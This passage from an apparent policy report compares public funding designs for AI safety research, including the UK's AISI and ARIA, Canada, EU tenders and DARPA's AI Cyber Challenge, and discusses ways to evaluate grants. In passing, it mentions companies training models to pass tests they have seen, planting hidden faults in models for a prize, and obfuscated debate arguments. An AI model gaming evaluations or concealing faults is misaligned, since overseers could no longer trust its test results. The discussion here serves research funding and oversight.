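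The cancellation also left the tools without a planned maintainer. The teams building them were due to hand their code to the new organisation in August or September 2027. Ammann now lists maintenance, documentation and governance among the programme's unanswered questions. The tools could still attract enough outside users to maintain them, but the programme has only until the end of 2027 to arrange this.

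ARIA then changed the applications work too, dropping a planned second round on systems that combine software with physical processes, such as drug supply chains, to concentrate on cybersecurity. One team had already interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA honored its contracts by letting existing projects finish and said it might extend a few of the best, but the change disappointed teams that had been counting on the second round.

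Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, replaced him as director. In her thesis, she also gives up on early international agreement to a gatekeeper, which she considers less likely than before. The aim is now to make society more resilient by verifying important software and infrastructure. This is a bigger change than the £18 million transfer suggests, because the programme has moved, in this report's terms, from the safety of the AI model towards systemic AI safety.

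Cybersecurity is a sensible place to try formal verification because it has worked there before. In an earlier DARPA programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Verification has stayed rare because the work grows quickly with the size of the software, but ARIA hopes AI can do much of it. By December 2026, a later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invited proposals at any time, with reviews every quarter and work in eight-week cycles. ARIA may fund nobody in a given quarter, and it had not yet announced the winners of the call that closed in July.

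ARIA funds an unusually wide range of applicants. According to ARIA (2024), individuals, companies, charities and universities can all apply, and it pays all eligible costs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, an earlier page on the programme, lists six teams working on its social and legal side. Four are not based at universities, including the Institute for Law & AI and the AI & Democracy Foundation. Groups like these lead none of AISI's systemic projects. ARIA can also transfer a grant when a researcher changes employer. The programme often changes course, but if ARIA has agreed to fund a PhD student for a full doctorate, it keeps paying even if it ends the project early.

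The main weakness of the design is that it depends heavily on one person's judgement. Outside reviewers advise on individual proposals, but they can't easily correct a mistaken thesis, and a director who believes in it will tend to choose projects that assume it is right. Parliament and the National Audit Office can examine ARIA's work, though usually only after it has spent the money. In this case the director noticed the problem himself, but a more stubborn director could have used the same freedom to continue.

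### Canada's two streams

Canada splits its AI Safety Institute's research between two bodies. CIFAR runs researcher-led projects, while the National Research Council, the federal government's own research organisation, carries out government-directed work.

The division protects each kind of research from the other. The government can direct staff to a minister's urgent question without cancelling the grant of a statistician whose idea may need three years to produce anything. If both drew on a single fund, the government could easily divert the statistician's money to the urgent work. AISI similarly divides work between its own scientists and its grantees, but its staff write the questions for both. In Canada, a separate charity runs the researchers' stream, and two academics, Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot, direct it.

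Brooks reports that CIFAR's stream had reached sixteen projects by February 2026, including the four it contributed to AISI's Alignment Project. The others are smaller "Catalyst Projects" and "Solution Networks", which are meant to produce practical solutions as well as research. In November 2025, CIFAR launched networks on synthetic evidence in the legal system and on inequality between languages. AISI's alignment team is unlikely to ask about either subject, so a researcher-led stream seems to bring in different questions.

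CIFAR's alignment programme may be less good at bringing in new researchers. Three of the four researchers who lead its projects already held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which CIFAR supports. Four projects are too few to judge the whole programme by, and chair-holders are likely to be good applicants. But because CIFAR runs both the chairs and the grants, it should probably publish how many applications came from outside its network.

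Having two streams can also leave researchers in each unaware of the other's work. A university team might find a flaw in a system that a federal department uses without the department's officials ever reading the paper, or government scientists might spend months on a problem that a CIFAR team has nearly solved. Regular meetings between the two groups would cost little. They matter more in Canada than at AISI, where the Research Sponsor already works with both the grantees and the institute's own scientists.

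### The European Union's safety tenders

The European Commission's AI Office needs outside research for a more immediate purpose, enforcing the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, the office can evaluate general-purpose AI models, and the Commission can ask a company to reduce a model's risks or restrict its availability. *Belgija*, a copy of the official notice on lrvalstybe.lt, says the office wants contractors to help it monitor compliance. The office also has some expertise of its own, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports how many of the office's staff work on AI safety.

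In July 2025 the EU AI Office invited bids for contracts worth €9.08 million, divided into six lots. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* lists the risks that five of the lots cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyber-attacks; loss of human control; harmful manipulation; and risks to society more broadly. The lots on CBRN threats and loss of control are worth €1.8 million each, and the one on cyber-attacks €2 million. The Digital Europe Programme is funding the contracts, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

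The contractors first hold workshops with the AI Office to describe how a model could cause harm and what level of risk should trigger concern. They then build tests for those dangers. The tests will be private to the Commission, according to AuftragSelect's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, another copy of the notice. Keeping them private makes sense because a company that had seen a test could train its model to pass it without making the model safer. But it also prevents other scientists from finding mistakes in the tests, which could be a problem for the Commission if a company disputed a restriction and asked to see the evidence.

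A contractor could build exactly the test the Commission requested and then discover that a model's score is a poor measure of the danger. The workshops reduce this risk by letting experts revise the specification before they build anything. The workshops also give private contractors some influence over what a regulator considers dangerous, so the Commission should check the contractors' thresholds with people who have no share in the contract.

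A consortium led by FAR.AI won the lot on weapons. It plans to produce threat models, tests and assessments of leading models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Another member, SecureBio (2026), announced its part on 3 February 2026, about 23 weeks after bids closed, and said it already had a similar contract from US CAISI. Because SecureBio advises both the EU and the US government, they should find it easier to compare their results, but a blind spot in its methods could affect both.

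Tenders favour organisations with this kind of record, since a buyer that needs a working test has little reason to choose a beginner. Many researchers are also unfamiliar with tenders. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that safety specialists are missing such opportunities, which it values at €500,000 to more than €9 million each. A newcomer's best chance is probably to join an experienced consortium, where a small partner can contribute one skill without managing the whole contract.

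### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 and rewarded teams for AI systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. Its focus was using AI to protect ordinary software, not the safety of AI itself, but it is a well-documented example of how a government prize can work. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call it the largest competition so far for building such systems.

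The target was open-source software, code that anyone can read and reuse, which many hospitals and energy companies depend on. Each system had to find a flaw, prove it was real and write a working patch to repair it. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, teams also earned points for speed and accuracy. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, describes three practice rounds, held before the final, that didn't count towards the result.

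DARPA paid $22.5 million in prizes over two rounds. After the semifinal in August 2024, it announced $2 million for each of the seven best teams (DARPA, 2024). It awarded another $8.5 million at the final a year later, when Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

For the final, DARPA's organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the systems found 54 of the flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), in an average of 45 minutes. Running all the systems cost about $359,000, or roughly $152 per successful task, excluding the salaries of the people who spent two years building them.

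The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that 12 were in Java programs and six were in C programs. The systems patched 11 of the Java flaws but none of the C flaws. If each patch was for a flaw the systems had found, they patched about 80% of the planted flaws they discovered and 61% of the real ones. Eighteen flaws are too few for a firm conclusion, but the failure to patch any of the C flaws suggests that a good score on planted flaws doesn't guarantee good results on real ones.

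Most of the financial risk fell on the competitors. Ninety teams entered and seven reached the final, so 83 received nothing from either round. The $22.5 million in prizes averaged $250,000 per entrant. A team with average chances that expected to spend more than this had reason to enter only if it also valued the publicity or the experience. DARPA reduced the risk for some teams. Its $2 million semifinal prizes could pay for another year of work, and it had earlier awarded Trail of Bits $1 million.

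DARPA required all seven finalists, not only the three winners, to publish their systems as open source, and it supports teams that want to turn them into products. Four systems came out on the day of the final, and the other three were due within weeks. Zhang and colleagues later studied the source code and the records of what each system did, so researchers can learn from the losing entries too.

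A prize for alignment would be much harder to design. A computer can check thousands of times whether a patch stops an attack, but nobody has a comparable check for whether a capable AI system shares its developers' aims. An organiser could train models with hidden faults and score teams on finding them, which would at least produce a clear winner. But planted faults might be easier to detect than ones that arise on their own, just as the competition's systems did better on planted flaws than on real ones. Prizes seem most useful for narrow parts of AI safety where judges can agree beforehand on what counts as success.

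### How the designs compare with AISI's grants

How much risk a funder can pass to researchers depends largely on how precisely it can describe the result it wants. DARPA could make the teams carry most of the risk because it could measure whether a patch worked. The European Commission can describe the test it wants to buy but can't tell in advance whether that test will predict real harm, so it shares the risk with its contractors. AISI and ARIA often can't specify the result at all, so they carry most of the risk themselves.

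Speed is harder to compare. ARIA planned to decide its cancelled £18 million competition less than seven weeks after the deadline. That is faster than the Alignment Project, but ARIA expected far fewer applicants and much longer applications. The 23 weeks for the European tender are counted up to a winner's own announcement, and the Commission may have told the bidders earlier. The DARPA competition took two years, but that includes building the systems, whereas AISI grantees have barely started work when they receive a decision.

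| Design | Who sets the question | Who bears the risk of failure | Speed | Openness to newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's grants | AISI's staff, though applicants can propose other questions | Mostly the funders, but grantees have to spend their own money first | Decision planned 8 to 10 weeks after the Alignment Project's first deadline | Wide in the Alignment Project, with applicants from 42 countries, but a track record helps |
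| AI Forge | US agencies and AI companies | Mostly the US government | New call about every six months; projects of up to a year | Any US university can apply, but only once per round and with a US citizen or permanent resident in charge |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | The programme director | Mostly ARIA, but applicants lose their effort if it changes course | Quarterly reviews; eight-week work cycles | Individuals, companies, charities and universities |
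| Canada's two streams | Researchers at CIFAR; the government at the National Research Council | Mostly the public funders | One-year alignment awards, with a possible second year | Researchers in Canada, often ones CIFAR already supports |
| EU safety tenders | The European Commission | The contractor if it doesn't deliver; the Commission if it ordered the wrong test | About 23 weeks from the deadline to a winner's announcement | Limited in practice, except through an experienced consortium |
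| AI Cyber Challenge | DARPA | Mostly the competitors | Two years from launch to final result | Open to the public, but teams needed money of their own to start |

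## What the funded research has achieved

The AI safety grants have produced a few papers so far, and many of the projects are still under way or have only recently finished. No government seems to have said publicly that it based a test, standard or policy on the papers, and neither AISI nor NSF seems to have published an evaluation of its programme. The grants also don't end with a score, unlike DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, whose organisers could announce on the day it ended how many security flaws the teams had found and repaired.

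| Programme | When projects should finish | Published work | Money for a next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Early 2026 | At least one paper by a project's leaders | Planned in 2024, but no awards announced |
| Challenge Fund | Unclear, since AISI hasn't named the winners | None that readers can match to an award | None announced |
| Alignment Project | Between mid-2026 and early 2028 | At least one paper that acknowledges the fund | Second round promised, then described as unlikely in 2026 |
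| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Some as late as 2028 | A workshop report in 2025 | None, as NSF has archived the programme |

### Plans and results

Most official accounts of this research describe plans. NSF's announcement of its 11 awards listed what each team would try to do. Researchers at Princeton, for example, would develop a system that continuously monitors a robot and intervenes when necessary. The announcement can't show which teams succeeded, but NSF's grantees have probably published the most because they have had the longest time to work.

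The systemic projects should be finished, since work was due to start in February 2025 and AISI expected results over 12 months. The researchers had to report every quarter, so the programme's managers should hold about 80 reports on the 20 projects. At half a day per project, one member of staff could use these reports to write a public summary of each project in ten working days.

Research is harder to trace to the Challenge Fund, because readers who don't know who won its grants have to rely on acknowledgements in papers.

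The Alignment Project has funded at least one finished paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Coefficient Giving co-funded the work, so it is difficult to say how much of the result to credit to either funder. The paper is still better evidence of completed work than the far more detailed descriptions AISI published when it announced the awards.

### Working out where someone took a photograph

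The grant for the systemic project on photographs and privacy very likely supported *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether 25 AI models could locate a photograph from its visible content. All three of the project's leaders are among the paper's authors, and it appeared about six months after the project was due to begin, though matching names and dates don't prove that the grant supported it.

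The researchers used four existing collections of photographs with known locations. They removed the location data stored in the image files, then asked each model to name the country, city, neighbourhood and exact place, and to give coordinates. They then calculated the distance over the Earth's surface between each guess and the true location. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best on the main distance measure for all four collections.

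| Photographs | GPT-4.1's result |
|---|---|
| Images like those on social media | 61% within 1 km |
| 237 outdoor photographs from Flickr | 23% within 1 km |
| 3,000 outdoor photographs from Flickr | 19% within 1 km |
| 500 street-level images from around the world | 12% within 100 km |

The street-level result is much weaker than the others because a guess could be 100 km out and still count. About 85% of the social-media-like images contained text, which could include a shop sign or street name, so they offered more clues than an ordinary road would. The 61% figure applies to images like these and would probably be too high for a photograph of someone's back garden.

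The result is still worrying because a stalker doesn't need every guess to be right. Suppose someone posts five photographs from the same area and the model has a 61% chance of placing each within a kilometre. If its errors were independent, it would get at least two right 92% of the time, and two matching answers would be a strong hint. The real chance could be lower, because errors on photographs of one neighbourhood wouldn't be fully independent.

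The ranking of the best models means less than the paper suggests. Grainge and colleagues say that GPT-4.1 significantly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the scores on the social-media-like images were 61% and 60%. All 25 models have whole-number percentages on that collection, so the researchers may have rounded the scores or tested each model on only about 100 of the 1,000 images. With 100 images, the 95% margin of error on the top score would be about ten percentage points either way.

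The gap between companies' own services and downloadable models is more useful to a policymaker. The best downloadable model placed 36% of the social-media-like images within a kilometre of their true location. A company can add safeguards to a service it runs, but it can't enforce them on a model that someone has downloaded. At the time of the tests, safeguards on the leading services could therefore have made precise tracking harder, at least until downloadable models caught up.

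The paper covers only part of the project, which, according to its title, was meant to both assess and mitigate the risks. Grainge and colleagues list their contributions as a comparison of models and an analysis of the dangers, but not a defence, which is harder to find. Companies have since replaced the models they tested, although other researchers can run the same test on newer ones.

### Whether anyone in government uses the results

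AISI's staff may have run a test like this on unreleased models without announcing it. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that he saw technical research inform important policy choices many times, and that much of this happened out of public view.

The lack of public examples is stronger evidence that officials have made limited use of the social projects than of the security ones. Officials have good reason to keep quiet about a test for dangerous cyber abilities, because attackers and AI companies could learn from the details. They have much less reason to hide research on how hospitals should oversee AI, or on training for union members. If the Health and Safety Executive had changed its guidance on chemical plants because of its systemic project, it would need to tell the plants' operators. But guidance can take longer to write than a one-year grant lasts, so it may be too early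 to expect any.

An official evaluation could look for unpublished uses of the research by interviewing officials in confidence, reading final reports and checking whether AISI's staff had adopted any of the grantees' tests. Setting aside 1% of the Alignment Project's £27 million would provide £270,000 for this, which seems reasonable for a fund that may have successors. The evaluation would be a better guide to what the fund achieved than a count of papers, since academics would have published something during those years anyway.

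### How to measure what a grant adds

To find out what a grant added, an evaluator has to estimate what the winner would have done without it. Comparing all winners with all rejected applicants would be misleading, because the winners were probably stronger to begin with.

A better method compares applicants just above and just below the funding line. Suppose a panel marks proposals out of 100 and can fund those that score 70 or more. Teams with 71 and 69 are probably about equally good, but only the first gets a grant. If teams just above the line later publish noticeably more AI safety research than teams just below it, the grants are the likely reason.

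Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. If *X* is an applicant's score, *c* the funding line and *Y* the later result, such as the number of papers, the effect of crossing the line is:

effect = lim(*x*↓*c*) E[*Y* | *X* = *x*] − lim(*x*↑*c*) E[*Y* | *X* = *x*]

The first term is the average result as scores approach the line from above, and the second is the average as they approach from below.

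When funders don't follow the scores exactly, the evaluator divides the jump in results at the funding line by the jump in the chance of a grant. If crossing the line raises the chance of funding from 20% to 80%, and the average number of papers from 2.0 to 2.6, each grant accounts for one extra paper (0.6 ÷ 0.6).

A fund that wants to attract newcomers has to choose carefully which result to measure. An economist who fails to win an alignment grant may go back to studying auctions and publish as many papers as before. A count of all papers would then show no effect, even if a grant would have moved two years of the economist's work into AI safety. AISI would do better to count alignment research, while recognizing that the public loses some economics research in exchange.

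### Energy companies and health researchers

Two American studies used comparisons of this kind and reached quite different results. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied small firms that applied to the US Department of Energy for research grants. Officials ranked the firms in each competition, so Howell could compare those on either side of the funding cutoff. An early grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital from about 10% to 19%. It also increased patenting and revenue, and the benefits were larger for firms that had more trouble raising money. The later grants of about $1 million seemed to do much less.

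Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied applications for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000. A grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. The increase was probably small because many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere and carried on, so the result doesn't mean that each paper cost $1.7 million to produce.

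The same difference may exist among applicants for AI safety money. After a rejection, a small charity with no reserves may have to abandon its project, much like Howell's firms without other finance. A well-known professor at a rich university can probably find another sponsor, though perhaps not for alignment work. If this pattern holds, AISI gets more additional research by funding applicants with few alternatives, who are also the most likely to struggle with payment in arrears.

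Howell's study also gives some support to small first grants. The energy firms used the money largely to build and test prototypes, which made their technology easier for investors to judge. A £200,000 safety grant could pay for a first experiment that makes a research idea easier to judge in the same way. But an energy firm with a successful prototype could seek venture capital, while a university team that has found a better way to oversee AI in hospitals may have to rely on another grant.

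### Why 20 or 60 awards are too few

AISI would struggle to repeat these studies with its own results. If half of unsuccessful applicants published a relevant paper within two years without a grant, a comparison of the Alignment Project's 60 winners with the 41 shortlisted applicants it rejected would have a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points on the difference in publication rates. The study would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if the grants raised the publication rate from 50% to nearly 80%.

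Even that calculation is optimistic, because it includes applicants far from the funding line. With only 15 applicants on each side of the line, the margin of error would be about 36 points. For the systemic grants, comparing the 20 winners with 20 near misses would give a margin of about 31 points. To detect an effect as large as the one Howell found on venture capital, an evaluator would need about 240 unfunded applicants near the line and 240 funded ones, which is four times as many winners as the Alignment Project had.

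Averages are also a poor guide if most of the value comes from a few projects. If one alignment project in 100 produced a major advance, a fund that backed 60 projects would have a 55% chance of producing none, however well AISI had chosen them. Another fund that was no better could look far more successful by luck.

The Alignment Project may not have had a single cutoff score for funding. Applicants had to pass five criteria, and each donor could score applicants in its own way. An evaluator would need to know which score decided each application.

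AISI could still learn something fairly cheaply by asking the 41 rejected applicants whether they went ahead with their projects. If 20 had done most of the proposed work with other money, that would suggest many of the winners could have done so too. The estimate would be rough, because the rejected proposals were probably weaker and the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points. AISI could also keep its panel's scores and pool them with those of other funders, which would allow a proper study once there are several hundred cases. Using a lottery to choose among borderline proposals would make the comparison between funded and rejected applicants even more reliable.

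### The second round of the Alignment Project

A larger sample would require more rounds, but the second round, promised for the summer of 2026, doesn't seem to have opened. AISI still expected it in March but no longer did by August.

AISI has not given a reason. The fund had awarded all its announced money, AISI's parent department had just closed, and some of the people who ran the fund had left. On 15 June, Jack Clark (2026) reported in the AI newsletter *Import AI 461* that researchers from AISI's alignment team had formed a non-profit with Timaeus, a group that studies the theory of alignment. They first called it Sequent and later renamed it Resolution. Its founders include Irving, Pfau and their colleague Alex Holness-Tofts. More of AISI's team were due to join.

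The departures came when AISI would have been preparing the second round. Running another round with fewer experienced people to act as Research Sponsors would have been difficult. But the timing doesn't show whether the departures or the lack of money came first, and some of the team may have left partly because they knew there was no money for another round. Irving attributed his departure to family reasons and did not mention the fund.

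The founders' new organisation, Resolution, has much more money than the programme they left. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, it was approaching 30 staff and had raised $160 million from Coefficient Giving in its first couple of months. That sum is nearly five times the Alignment Project's total of about $34 million. Resolution could produce more alignment research than a second round would have, but it plans to spend the money mainly on its own staff and computing. It says only that it may explore making grants to others in future.

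Resolution also offers newcomers a poor substitute, because it doesn't plan to recruit researchers who still need substantial mentoring. It acknowledges that it may make things harder for them by hiring experienced people whom other groups need. Some of the Alignment Project's grantees may also have lost their Sponsor partway through a project, although Irving said he would continue to advise AISI.

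A lack of money alone would be a less convincing reason for a gap in 2027, since repeating the Alignment Project at its full £27 million would use less than a quarter of AISI's additional £120 million. But AISI doesn't seem to have opened any of the other academic grant programmes it said in August it expected to run.

### The missing half of the systemic programme

AISI planned a second phase of the systemic programme to extend the most promising projects. The first 20 awards left at least £4.5 million of the £8.5 million maximum unallocated.

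AISI doesn't appear to have announced any second-phase awards. Its plans may have changed before it named the winners, since the announcement's section on next steps mentions only the 12 months of research. The government had promised "up to" £8.5 million, so it wasn't committed to spending it all. Some of the money not awarded may have paid for administration, or the budget may have lapsed at the end of a financial year. AISI may also have moved money to the £5 million Challenge Fund, which it launched a month after the systemic projects were due to start, but no official statement connects the two.

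The missing phase weakens the original case for seed grants, which assumed that somebody would later fund the best projects. With £4.5 million, AISI could have given nine teams another £500,000 each. Howell's results suggest that losing this funding might do little harm to a team that can attract private investment. The harm is probably greater for the universities that led 17 of the 20 projects, since research on public services or workers' skills rarely produces anything an investor can buy.

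### 205 days from launch to announcement

The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025, and the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the first awards 205 days later, on 20 February 2026. Applicants probably learned their results sooner, because the UK AI Security Institute planned to tell them by 19 November, 112 days after the launch.

One way to compare this delay with progress in AI is METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete. METR estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR calculated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a longer doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

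At those rates, the length of task would grow three to five times in 205 days and roughly double in 112, so a model an applicant planned to study in September could be well behind the best by the time the project began. The figures don't measure general intelligence, because METR's tasks mostly involve software, and METR considers its measurements unreliable for the longest tasks.

The research usually takes longer than the selection. A 12-month project that started in December 2025 would finish about 16 months after the fund's launch. If capabilities doubled every four months, they would double four times over that period, a 16-fold increase. Making the decision 100 days sooner would avoid less than one of those doublings. For research that depends on the latest model, a shorter project or a quick interim report may help more than faster selection.

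Resolution makes a related argument for putting researchers in one organisation. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months, and superintelligence arrives within a few years, they will have very few chances to build on each other's work. Its founders were raising money for a large organisation when they wrote this, and many experts expect AI to develop more slowly. But grant funds do have this problem, because a fund that took 16 months from launch to results, and waited for one round's findings before opening the next, could complete only two rounds in three years.

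### Which research loses value

Delay is most harmful to tests of particular models. The 61% score on photographs was a useful warning in August 2025, but users now need to know what current models can do. Research on attacks can go out of date even faster, because a company may fix the weakness before the paper is published. A test's method may remain useful after its scores are out of date, so a funder could ask grantees to release tests that others can easily rerun.

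Research on a lasting problem stays relevant much longer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, Irving describes experiments that he and Beth Barnes worked on at OpenAI. People debated physics questions in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Some debaters won with obfuscated arguments, the problem that AISI later asked outsiders to study. The experiments used people, so new models haven't made them obsolete, and Irving says the problem still has no good solution.

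Some experiments may give more useful results if researchers wait for better models. Irving says that today's models lose accuracy after a few exchanges in a debate, whereas people can continue for dozens. A researcher who tested long debates now might conclude that the method fails when the models just aren't good enough yet.

Progress in AI could reduce the value of some grants for theoretical research. Resolution reports that AI systems have recently made progress in mathematical research and that coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025. A two-year grant for a mathematician to prove a clearly stated theorem might look expensive if a model can prove it in a week. Resolution's founders think choosing the right definitions and deciding which theorems are worth proving are harder than the proofs themselves. Grants for this work should hold their value longer, although applicants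 will find it harder to say in advance what they will deliver.

The same tools could make other projects cheaper. A team that applied in September 2025 might have budgeted for a programmer to run its experiments, then found a few months later that a coding agent could do much of the work. The team could spend the savings on more experiments, but under DSIT's agreement it would need written consent to change the funded activities. Quick approval of such changes would recover some of the time lost during selection.

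Research on workplaces and public services probably goes out of date at a moderate rate. Advice about one chatbot's errors may be obsolete after the next update, but a hospital will still need to decide who checks an AI system's work and who can switch it off.

A correct result can arrive too late to be used. AI companies choose their training methods as they build each model, and changing them later takes time and money. If a theorem about debate were proved in 2030 instead of 2027, a company that had spent those three years building its safety work around another method would have less reason to use it.
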